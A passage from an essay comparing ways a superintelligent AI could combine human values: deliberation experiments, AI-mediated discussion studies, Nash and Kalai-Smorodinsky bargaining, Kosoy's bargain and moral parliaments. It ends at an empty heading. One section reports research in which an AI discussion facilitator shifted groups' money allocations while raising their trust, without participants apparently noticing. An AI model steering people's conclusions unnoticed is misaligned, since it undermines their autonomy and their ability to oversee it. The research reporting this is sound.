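The weekend also offers some support for Yudkowsky's hope that reflection would weaken hatred between groups. Democrats' ratings of how warmly they felt towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. The ten Republicans with the most extreme opinions warmed the most, from 5 to 29. The change may have come from spending three days in polite company with opponents they might otherwise never have met,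 rather than from better arguments.

Sunstein attributes the lack of systematic polarisation in Fishkin's groups to their setting, where everyone receives material on each issue. Dallas differed from Colorado in its mix of people as well as its briefings and moderators, so comparing the two can't show which of these mattered most. Fishkin and colleagues write that some of the effects faded, but that voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an account by the poll's team in Persuasion, reports that participants mostly voted in 2020 in line with the policy views they had held after the weekend.

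### The person in the middle

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) tested discussion without moderators or briefings among 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. Each person privately rated the acceptability of an action, such as an abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 to 10, and their confidence in that judgment. Groups of three then had two minutes to try to agree on a shared number. In Buenos Aires, everyone then gave a second private rating.

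The group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of these discussions and more moderate in 42.5%. The moderating shifts were larger, about 1.5 points compared with 1.1. Groups were more likely to agree if the people with extreme views were unsure of them and the person in the middle was confident. That person also had the most influence on the shared rating.

This helps to explain why a group's composition matters. If three members start at 0, 5 and 10, the middle view is also the average. If they start at 0, 9 and 10, the middle view is 9 but the average is 6.3. If this second group settles near 9, it has become more extreme, and the person who started at 0 has moved about 9 points. Lopsided groups that reached agreement were less likely to become more moderate, as one would expect if they tended to settle near their starting majority.

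To check whether people would have changed their ratings anyway, the researchers had 98 students rate the scenarios twice without discussion, then combined them into imaginary groups of three. In these groups, one extreme member's first rating did not predict the opposite member's second rating. In the real groups that reached agreement, each one-point difference in the extreme member's first rating predicted a difference of about a third of a point in the opposite member's second rating. There was no such link in the real groups that failed to agree.

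This suggests that people at opposite extremes influenced each other, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Open-minded people may be more likely both to agree and to change their views, so reaching agreement may not be what changed them. Also, the students spent the time between their two ratings on a quiz about city populations. A better comparison would have had them think about the moral questions on their own.

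### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can also help a group to decide without bringing its members closer to agreement. Suppose a town has to choose between coal, gas and wind power. A third of its people rank them in that order. Another third prefer gas, then wind, then coal, and the rest prefer wind, then coal, then gas. Majorities then prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. Each person's preferences are consistent, unlike those of Arbital's pizza customer, but the majority's preferences are circular.

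Now suppose the townspeople discuss the choice and come to see it as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with gas in between. The people who like wind best realise that gas is cleaner than coal, so they move gas up to second place. Nobody has changed their first choice, but gas now beats both of the others.

Political scientists call preferences like these single-peaked. The options fit on a line, and each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's preferences fit the same line, majority voting can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the winner is the favourite of the person in the middle. One measure of how close a group comes to this is the largest share of its members whose preferences fit one line. In the town, that share rises from two thirds to everyone.

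*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports this share for thirteen issues in nine Deliberative Polls, ranging from electricity in Texas to the British monarchy. It rose by about 10 percentage points on average. The increase came from issues that people had not thought about much before. On three prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, the share barely changed. It rose by about 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end, compared with about 5 points among the rest.

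Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. This is consistent with the results from Dallas, where the parties moved closer mainly on questions that had divided them sharply. But Yudkowsky's coherence requires people to want the same thing, and people who share a view of the options can still want different ones. A shared view would be more useful to a design that ended in a vote.

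List and colleagues accept that people could also reach a shared view of the options by thinking alone, though an experiment within one of their polls suggests that most of the improvement came from the event itself.

### When an AI runs the discussion

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind AI system that helps groups find common ground. One language model drafts statements from the members' written opinions, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. The members then criticise a draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements.

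*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after mediation, so some people apparently changed their minds rather than only endorsing a well-worded statement. The first drafts of the statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised drafts gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

Later work has been less encouraging about agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 879 people in total. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among charities, and groups that agreed more had more say over the final payments. Having an AI guide the discussion did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred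 having the AI and reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where it influenced the result.

The finding about influence came from an exploratory analysis, and the AI models date from 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. But the finding suggests a problem for the collective design, in which an AI would have to simulate the whole conversation. The AI could change what people conclude without changing how much they agree, and they might not notice. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly denied that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence them, but Parisi and colleagues' result makes this weaker evidence that the moderators were neutral.

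AI might also correct some causes of polarisation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that adds missing arguments to a group's discussion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people could switch groups between rounds, and some had an AI that suggested messages. The study reports that these suggestions can make people less likely to sort themselves by opinion. Sorting matters for Yudkowsky's proposal because he would include only the social influences that people want. If they mostly want the company of those who agree with them, their extrapolated communities could resemble the Colorado groups.

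*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That is closer to extrapolation, but it adds the question of whether the representatives influence one another as the people would. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this, since it reports shortfalls when only AI systems discussed medical questions.

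### Facts, pressure or better arguments

People who change their minds in a discussion may have learned facts, given in to pressure or heard a better argument. Learning facts probably explains part of the change. Across seven of the topics that List and colleagues studied, participants' scores on factual questions rose by an average of 22 points out of 100. If learning facts explained all of the change, Fred could reach the same view alone once he knew everything the AI knows.

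Fishkin and colleagues argue that information alone isn't enough to change people's opinions. In earlier polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received information but did not discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. But giving people a briefing paper doesn't make them think hard about it, and the researchers expect people to reason more carefully when they have to justify their views to others. An AI that extrapolated Fred alone could assume that he thought carefully, so it might not need the discussion.

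It is also hard to tell whether a change was an improvement. On factual questions, researchers can compare the answers with the truth. Navajas, Niella and colleagues, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found that combining the conclusions of a few small groups gave better estimates than averaging the answers of a large crowd. Abortion has no agreed answer to compare with, so a group that reaches a consensus on it may have found a better view or just one that its members find more comfortable.

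An AI might try to extrapolate Fred alone but have him imagine what his neighbours would say. People seem to be bad at predicting such conversations. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) had pairs of people discuss moral issues and asked other people to imagine such discussions. The real pairs agreed more often than those imagining the discussions expected. A predictor much better than a person might not make this mistake.

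A direct test would give two sets of people the same information and time to think, and have one set reflect alone and the other together. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) comes close. Its participants either watched an irrelevant video, reflected alone, or reflected with an AI's help. They all then discussed a policy in groups of three. The study can show how private reflection affects a later discussion, but it has no comparison group that only reflected alone.

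### What would favour each design

It would support the collective design if people who reflected together reached conclusions that they still endorsed when alone again, and that equally informed people missed after thinking alone for as long. The conclusions would also have to be much the same whoever took part. If they depended on the other members or the moderator, or if people dropped them after leaving the group, that would favour extrapolating people separately. Agreement alone would not favour the collective design, since the Colorado groups also came to agree more.

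Experiments so far show that discussion can change people's opinions, and that the direction of the change depends on who takes part and probably on how the discussion is run. So it is hard to treat shared reflection as a neutral way of finding out what people really want. Reflecting alone isn't neutral either, because people start with whatever one-sided arguments they grew up with, and the AI would have to supply the other arguments.

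None of these discussions lasted more than a few days, but Yudkowsky imagines people growing up together for decades. Over that time, the influence of any one conversation might fade, or it might shape all the later ones. An AI that was good enough at extrapolating people could test this by running Fred's life forward many times with different neighbours. If he reached much the same wishes each time, there would be good reason to trust what he had learned from his neighbours. If his wishes varied widely, Yudkowsky would call this a large spread, and under his rules the AI should give those wishes less weight.

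## How would separately extrapolated people strike a bargain?

The best argument for extrapolating people separately is that each person keeps their own standpoint. In a collective design, the villager's wish to keep her valley free of machines is one of many that go into a single result, and if other wishes outweigh it, nobody owes her anything for the loss. In a bargain, the others need her agreement, so they have a reason to offer her something in return for the valley.

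### Separate people, separate losses

In *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) illustrates the idea with a parent's decision. A child has a painful disability, and treating it means moving to the city, where the child will miss old friends and the countryside. If the treatment will do the child more good than harm, the parent may move. The decision is harder if a healthy sibling bears all the burdens instead, even if the gains and losses are as large as before, because the sibling gets nothing in return.

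Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total welfare. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. Steuwer finds an earlier version in David Gauthier, who argued in 1963 that adding up different people's desires treats them as the desires of a super-person, and that no such person exists.

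The objection applies to part of the collective design. Novikov pictures humanity as a single entity with conflicting desires. Yudkowsky argues for a single verdict because it keeps the rules open to change, so he doesn't need that picture. But his coherence rule adds up the strength of different people's wishes, so the mild wishes of very many people could in principle outweigh one person's strongest wish. He gives objections extra protection, which makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out.

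Utilitarians reply that they can value each person separately and still accept trade-offs between them. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that anyone who would tax high earners to help people in need already accepts burdening one person to benefit another. They deny that anyone could reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that burdens them.

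A bargain gives each party a veto because, as Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, an agreement needs everyone's consent. But how much the veto protects a party depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal. If everyone dies without a deal, the veto protects the villager only from futures she thinks are worse than death.

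Standard bargaining rules also ignore the moral relations between people, including the claims they have on one another. Rawls made the same complaint about utilitarianism in 1958. As Kıbrıs explains, the rules treat any two negotiations that offer the same utilities as the same problem. If two neighbours want the same field, the bargain will divide it in the same way whether or not one had promised it to the other, unless the promise affects what they want or what happens without a deal.

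### Nash's product rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational people should expect from a bargain if they are equally skilled and know each other's tastes. His answer was the outcome with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the outcome, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. Each party must get at least its fallback. If there are more parties, the product has one factor for each of them.

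Nash derived this rule from four conditions, or axioms:

- The outcome is efficient.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
- If the parties would choose an outcome from a long list of options, they still choose it when other options disappear from the list.

His proof that only the product rule satisfies all four conditions is short. He sets both fallbacks to zero and chooses the units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each party 1. No other outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first outcome could produce a larger product. He then adds imaginary options that make the problem symmetrical while keeping every total at or below 2. Efficiency and equal treatment now require the outcome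 that gives each party 1. When he removes the imaginary options, the parties must keep that outcome under the fourth condition.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

The fourth condition is the controversial one, and the juice example from earlier shows why. Ana's utilities were 10 for orange, 6 for apple and 1 for lemonade, and Ben's were 1, 6 and 10. The Nash solution is apple, with a product of 36. Suppose the helper then finds grape juice, which is worth 10 to Ana and 5.5 to Ben. Its product is 55, so the Nash solution switches to grape. Ben drops from 6 to 5.5, even though the helper has more to offer and the most Ana could get is still 10.

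Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that avoids this. They replaced the fourth condition with one called individual monotonicity. If new options appear and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same, a party must not end up worse off. For two parties, only one rule satisfies this and the other three conditions. It selects the efficient outcome at which

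(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

where m₁ is the most that the first party could get while the other still gets at least its fallback, and m₂ is the same for the second party. In the juice example, the solution is now a lottery with a two-thirds chance of grape and a one-third chance of lemonade. Ana and Ben each get 7, which is 70% of the most either could have.

With more than two parties, an efficient outcome with equal fractions may not exist. Suppose two people want sole possession of the same valley, while a third wants only a distant galaxy. A coin toss for the valley gives the first two half of their largest possible gain. To keep the fractions equal, the AI would have to withhold half of the galaxy's value from the third person, which would help nobody. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule by raising the smallest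 fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The third person then gets the whole galaxy.

This version resembles an idea that Steuwer attributes to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which is to choose the option that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. It respects people one at a time, but it can impose large losses on everyone else to give one person a small gain. Suppose the least satisfied of eight billion people could rise from 30% to 31% of their largest gain only if everyone else fell from 90% to 32%. Imai's rule would require this change. Nash's rule would not, because the change would make the Nash product far smaller.

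### Dividing one unit between A and B

Suppose A and B have to divide one unit of resources. A's utility is A's share, x, and B's is the square root of the remainder, √(1 − x). If they fail to agree, both get zero.

B is more averse to risk than A. B gets the same utility, 0.5, from a quarter of the resources as from a coin toss between all of them and none. B would therefore accept a guaranteed quarter in place of the coin toss, while A would want a guaranteed half.

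| Rule | A's fallback | A's share | B's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Nash | 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0.516 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.2 | 0.694 | 0.306 | 0.553 |

Nash's rule gives A more than half because moving a hundredth of the resources from B to A, starting from an equal split, raises A's gain by 2% but lowers B's utility by only about 1%, so the product rises. The product keeps rising until A has two thirds, where a further small transfer would raise A's gain and lower B's utility by the same percentage.

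At that point, A has 66.7% of A's maximum and B has 57.7% of B's. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, resources move from A to B until these fractions are equal. That happens when x = √(1 − x), so x = 0.618.

If A is guaranteed 0.2 without a deal, only the other 0.8 is left to bargain over. Nash's rule divides it in the same proportion as before, so A gets 0.2 plus two thirds of 0.8, or 0.733. B's share falls by a fifth, although neither the parties' wishes nor the total has changed. The choice of disagreement point can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

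B also gets less for being cautious. Kıbrıs works through the same numbers for the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff, and reports that in two-party bargaining generally, under both rules, a party does better if its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This makes sense if bargaining could break down, because a cautious party will give up more to avoid that. But caution is an odd reason for a benevolent AI to give someone less. If the AI will carry out the bargain anyway, B faces no risk of a breakdown, and may want the resources just as much as A does.

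The result also has limits. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A cautious party needs better terms to accept that risk, so caution can be an advantage under Nash's rule. Bargains over the whole future might well carry this risk. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* argues that the usual link is fragile under both rules, and can disappear when one party is more risk-averse than another almost, but not quite, everywhere.

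### Bargaining over the rule

A would prefer Nash's rule and B would prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so they may disagree about which to use. Kıbrıs says a bargaining rule can be understood either as a prediction of what negotiators will agree on or as a guide to what an arbitrator should recommend.

Nash's rule has strong support as a prediction. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two people take turns proposing a division, which the other accepts or refuses. Each refusal causes a delay, which makes any deal worth less to both. If each delay makes a deal worth a tenth less to A and B, and A makes the first offer, A gets 0.701. If it makes the deal worth a hundredth less, A gets 0.670. As the loss from delay shrinks towards zero, A's share approaches the 0.667 that Nash's rule gives.

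Eric van Damme designed a game in 1986 in which the parties propose rules instead of divisions. If their rules conflict, neither party may get more than its own rule would give it, and they apply both rules again to the options that remain. Suppose A names Nash's rule and B names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. After one round, A's rule still gives A 0.667, but B's now gives A 0.644 instead of 0.618. Further rounds bring the result of B's rule closer to that of A's. Van Damme found that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's rule. In an equilibrium, neither party would want to change its choice alone.

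B's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, changes its answer because it depends on the most each party could have had. Suppose A can't use more than two thirds of the resources, which is no less than either rule would have given A anyway. A's share under Nash's rule stays at 0.667, but under Kalai and Smorodinsky's it drops from 0.618 to 0.481, because A now needs less to reach any given fraction of A's maximum. A may feel cheated, though B could reply that someone who is easier to satisfy needs less.

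An AI that extrapolates people doesn't need to predict how they would haggle, so these games give it only a limited reason to use Nash's rule. The results are also for two players. In a real negotiation among billions, some parties could make deals without the rest, but both formulas assume that unless everyone agrees, there is no deal.

### Weights that come out of the bargain

Although Nash's rule maximises a product, its answer also maximises a weighted sum. If A's utility has a weight of 0.866 and B's has a weight of 1, the sum 0.866x + √(1 − x) is largest when x is 0.667. Each party's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain. B gains less than A, so a unit of B's utility counts for slightly more.

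The bargain doesn't seem to have found a group will that already existed. The weights give B's wishes a little more influence than A's, but nobody can work them out until they know the outcome. When A's fallback rises to 0.2, the weights change to 0.968 and 1. A person's wishes don't usually change because someone else gets a better alternative, so it would be strange if humanity's did.

A utilitarian, by contrast, chooses the weights first. With equal weights, the sum is largest when A has 0.75, whatever the fallbacks are. The utilitarian answer also depends on how the utilities are scaled. Multiplying B's numbers by ten doesn't change B's preferences, but maximizing the unweighted sum would then mean giving B everything. Under Nash's rule, the weight on B's utility would fall to a tenth of its previous value and the division would stay the same. This protects the parties from arbitrary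 choices of scale, but it also means the weights don't measure how much anyone's welfare matters.

An example in Nash's paper shows how the weights affect particular trades. Bill and Jack barter some possessions, and the solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, on scales that can't be compared. Bill gives up the ball although he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1. Because Jack gains less overall, each of his units has 2.4 times the weight of one of Bill's, so the ball counts for more if Jack has it.

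### A merged agent that tosses a coin

The parties could create a single agent to act for all of them instead of negotiating over every decision. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, argues that rational parties may refuse to do this if the new agent has to be rational in the standard sense of always choosing the action with the highest expected, or average, utility.

In Dai's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both can fail by fighting a destructive war or taking half the universe each.

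Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI create a third AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. It will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 90% for paperclips and 80% for staples, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI would know this in advance and refuse to merge. Dai thinks the staple AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success.

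A coin toss over which goal to pursue would come close to that. The paperclip AI would have a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 40% chance, and both prefer this to a war that neither wins. Nash's rule also selects the coin toss. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the rule to rival moral theories instead of people, and proves a result that covers this case. If there are only two options, and disagreement is as bad for each party as its worse option, the Nash solution is a lottery in which each party's chance of getting its favourite equals its weight, so two equally weighted parties would toss a fair coin.

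An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its options, because the value of the toss is the average of the two. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. If a success counts 9 for staples and 8 for paperclips, the two goals tie at 7.2, and the merged agent may toss the coin but has no reason to. If it then learns that the chance of success for staples is 81% rather than 80%, the tie breaks and it makes only staples. Parties who bargained again with the new figures would still choose the coin.

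Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise buy something worth 2, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI on its own would try its combination, because it expects 2.7 from doing so. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and try neither. The two AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

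The example of the safe matters less for extrapolated people if they know everything the AI knows, because many of their factual disagreements would disappear. Some might remain if people started with different assumptions about how to interpret evidence. But the two AIs in the paperclip example agree on every probability and still want their joint agent to do something that neither would do alone.

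Dai concludes that the usual standard of rationality was made for individuals and doesn't suit an agent that represents a group. This is a problem for treating a bargain as the will of humanity. If a person tossed a coin between two careers, we might infer that they liked both about equally. But when two parties agree to toss a coin between paperclips and staples, neither is indifferent to the result; they want incompatible things and are each willing to take a chance.

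The bargain is therefore more like a treaty than a decision by one mind. It settles what to do about the options the parties considered, but it doesn't create preferences for humanity as a whole that the AI could consult when something new turns up. The AI has to consult the parties again or follow whatever the agreement says about such cases. A sufficiently complete agreement would avoid this problem by covering every future event in advance, including the results of coin tosses.

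Nash's solution has some of the consistency expected of a single chooser. As long as the disagreement point stays fixed, it ranks outcomes by the product of the parties' gains over that point, so removing options it wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, removing such options can change the result, as A found when the unused options disappeared. People who want the result to look like one group's choice therefore have a reason to prefer Nash's solution, though that group would still like to gamble between its members' favourites.

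### Kosoy's bargain among everyone alive

Kosoy's 2021 proposal would use a bargain of this kind among everyone alive at the AI's launch, whom she calls users. They don't have to negotiate, because the AI calculates the outcome from their values. The disagreement point is everyone's death, so no user can end up with a future they consider worse than death.

Kosoy thinks Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is safer than Nash's, because Nash's could give a bad life to someone whom millions of people hate. She describes their rule as roughly maximising a minimum over all users, which is closer to Imai's version than to strict equality. She also discusses how to handle users whose wishes would wreck any agreement and people who misreport their values, and later adds a second round of bargaining.

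Kosoy expects the result to be at least as good as giving everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner wants. People who share an ideal could live together, and the AI could create new people to keep them company. The bargain should improve on this through trade. If Alice's utopia contains something that horrifies Bob but matters little to her, and Bob's contains something that horrifies Alice but matters little to him, they would agree to remove both.

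Kosoy's optimism depends on most people caring mainly about what happens near them. Suppose B wants only a hundredth of the universe and A wants as much of it as possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule can then give each of them about 99% of their largest possible gain. But if eight billion people all wanted as much of the universe as possible for themselves, each could get only an eight-billionth of it. She acknowledges that very large differences in how much users could gain might undermine the guarantee of a private utopia.

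She also lists what she wants from any solution. It should be acceptable to her, to key stakeholders, and to the vast majority of people, at least if they think it through rationally and argue in good faith. By "acceptable" she means much better than a universe of paperclips, and good enough that improving on it wouldn't be worth starting a war or an AI race. The solution should also miss as few opportunities for mutual gain as possible, and it should be a Schelling point, an option people naturally converge on.

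These are mostly conditions for peace rather than a theory of fairness. They don't require anyone to think the outcome is the best one, or even that the weights are right, which suits parties who distrust one another. But they leave a lot undecided. B may accept either 0.382 or 0.333 of the resources if the alternative is war, so requiring an acceptable outcome doesn't settle which of the two rules to use. The need for a natural meeting point doesn't clearly favour either rule, since economists have good arguments for both.

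A critic in the same online exchange objected that private utopias could waste almost everything of value. The critic guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, they might be halfway between paperclips and the best possible future. For a utilitarian, who would measure value on a linear scale, that is hardly better than paperclips. Kosoy answered that neither she nor the vast majority of people are utilitarians. She said that if most people were, the bargain would produce a universe that utilitarians liked.

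The critic was not a committed utilitarian either, and wanted a future that would still be good by the values they would settle on after long reflection. Kosoy doubts that reflection changes people's values much. She argues that if it does, an AI serving a single person would already have to handle the problem, so researchers should solve it there first. But once there is a bargain, it matters whether people reflect before or after making it. Someone who bargains first may give up distant galaxies for little in return and later come to care what happens there. In Kosoy's ideal there is only one bargain, so they could not get the galaxies back unless the original terms allowed for it.

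## Could a parliament or a division of resources replace the bargain?

People who disagree about the future may also disagree about which bargaining rule should choose it. A moral parliament and a division of resources are two other ways to combine the wishes of people extrapolated separately. In a moral parliament, delegates for different views negotiate and vote, and each view gets seats in proportion to its weight. In a division of resources, each party gets a share of the universe to use according to its extrapolated wishes, and can trade with the others.

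### How the parliament reaches a decision

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed the parliament for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009) illustrates the difficulty in *Moral uncertainty*. Creating a happy person might add 5 units to the world's total happiness but lower the average by 2, because everyone else is happier. Someone torn between maximising the total and maximising the average can't subtract 2 from 5, since the units measure different things.

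The parliament works in four steps:

1. The person gives each theory a probability, and each theory sends delegates in proportion to it.
2. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues.
3. They vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. The person does whatever gets the most votes.

The delegates' false belief makes large groups negotiate with small ones. Suppose 60 delegates favour one option and 40 favour another. Each side values its favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0, and both value a compromise at 0.8. Under majority rule, the 60 can get their favourite without negotiating. If the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, the 60 expect only 0.6 from voting for their favourite and the 40 expect 0.4, so everyone votes for the compromise.

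If the compromise is instead worth only 0.5 to each side, the 60 refuse it, because they expect 0.6 without it. Everyone votes for their own favourite and the 60 win outright, so the other 40 had no chance of winning, although they thought it was 40%.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) apply the method to Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who forbid eating pork. The largest group prefers the pie, while the linguine is permissible to the most delegates, 50 out of 100. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie, 10 firmly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the lentils.

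They admit that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict, and the linguine seems at least as likely to win. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the 40 delegates who count only human welfare would rather agree on linguine with the 50 who accept it. The other 10 would be outvoted, and if dinner is the only thing on the agenda, they have nothing to offer in exchange for a different meal.

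### What changes when delegates stand for people

Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would see through the pretence about the lottery, at least over time. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about the pretence, but an AI can't so easily keep people from knowing. In Arbital's account, an extrapolated person knows everything the AI knows, including how it will count the votes. If the AI hid this from its models of people, the 60 could complain that it had tricked them into accepting 0.8 when they could have had 1.

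Without the pretence, the AI has to choose between majority rule and a real lottery. Under majority rule, a bloc with more than half the seats doesn't need to negotiate. A real lottery could let a tiny group decide the whole future, and it also introduces the random-dictator baseline, which spoilers can exploit.

Seats also mean something different when delegates represent people. A theory has more seats in Kira's parliament because she thinks it is more likely to be true, and acting against a theory doesn't harm it. But a person who loses a vote may have to live with the result. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2021) contrasts theories of what an uncertain individual should do with public reason liberalism, a theory of how societies should handle disagreement. Supporters of public reason liberalism hold that a state may act only if it can justify the action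 to all reasonable people, and having the most votes doesn't provide that justification.

One advantage of the parliament does carry over to people. Nobody gains influence by caring more intensely, because each delegate's power comes only from its seats. Under Yudkowsky's coherence rule, it could help a group to alter itself to care enormously about one issue. In a parliament, that group would get no extra seats and could win on that issue only by conceding others.

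### Protecting animals by giving up other things

Bostrom's example is someone who gives 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The utilitarian delegates concede most questions in return for getting their way on the few they care about most. The person therefore gives part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival and otherwise lives selfishly.

Yudkowsky applies the idea to animal protection, arguing on Arbital that vegans don't need to seize control of the AI to secure it. Most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group of voters who strongly oppose it should be able to prevent it.

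Suppose ten out of a hundred delegates want a ban on farming animals, which is worth 100 to them. Keeping animal farming is worth only 1 to the other ninety. The two sides also disagree on nine other issues, each worth 5 to whichever side wins it. The ten offer to vote with the ninety on all nine in return for the ban.

| | The ten | The ninety |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, votes set the chances | 14.5 | 41.4 |
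| No deal, the majority always wins | 0 | 46 |
| The ten get the ban and concede the rest | 100 | 45 |

If votes set the chances, both sides gain from the deal. But if the ninety know that the majority always wins, they expect 46 without a deal and have no reason to accept 45. The deal therefore protects the animals only if the lottery is real or the majority doesn't know it would always win. The majority must also care little about farming. If keeping farms were worth 10 to the ninety instead of 1, they would expect 49.5 from the lottery and would refuse the deal.

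Yudkowsky mentions the parliament only as a comparison. His own coherence rule could protect the animals without a trade, but it requires a common scale for how strongly people feel, which a parliament doesn't need.

### What the 2014 attempt left open

Bostrom said his model was imprecise. In a comment reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he wrote that delegates should not be able to blackmail one another, but that he and Ord had not fully specified this condition. They also had no rule for setting the agenda. In 2014, the post invited readers to fill the gaps together, using a method mathematicians had developed for solving problems online through many small contributions.

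The agenda mattered a great deal. One contributor proposed a hundred delegates who would vote on ten bills in a fixed order. Another replied that some deals to trade votes on an earlier bill for votes on a later one would work in only one direction, so delegates would also bargain over the order.

Another contributor imagined a parliament with only one decision left to make, as might happen when someone is dying. Suppose 51 delegates think option A is very slightly better than option B, and 49 think it is vastly worse. The 49 have no other issue on which to offer concessions, so A wins. Contributors suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy bills that nobody will carry out, so that the 49 have something to trade. Dummy bills would again require deceiving the delegates.

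Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how many decisions the parliament should consider at once. If it takes them one at a time, it can produce cycles like the one in the town choosing its energy supply, and it can make a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than some other series. Considering every decision at once would avoid this, but no ordinary person could think through all of their future choices together. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

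A superintelligent AI might be able to handle the whole agenda at once. But delegates who can make any deal about entire futures face a bargaining problem again. The voting rule then matters mainly because it determines what each delegate gets if there is no deal.

Attempts to make the parliamentary model exact have drawn on bargaining theory. Some of the 2014 contributors proposed the Nash solution, with a random choice among the theories' favourite options as the disagreement point. One suggested giving some delegates more power by raising their gains to a higher exponent in the product that the solution maximises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later dropped voting and used a version of Nash's rule. They found that it achieved much of what people had hoped a parliament would, but so did a rival method that averages the theories' verdicts, and they left open which is better.

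Newberry and Ord keep the voting but don't fully specify the parliament. They write that finding an acceptable specification may be roughly as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. The parliament helps show how small groups can get what matters most to them, but the versions that have been specified exactly so far are bargains.

### Giving each party a share

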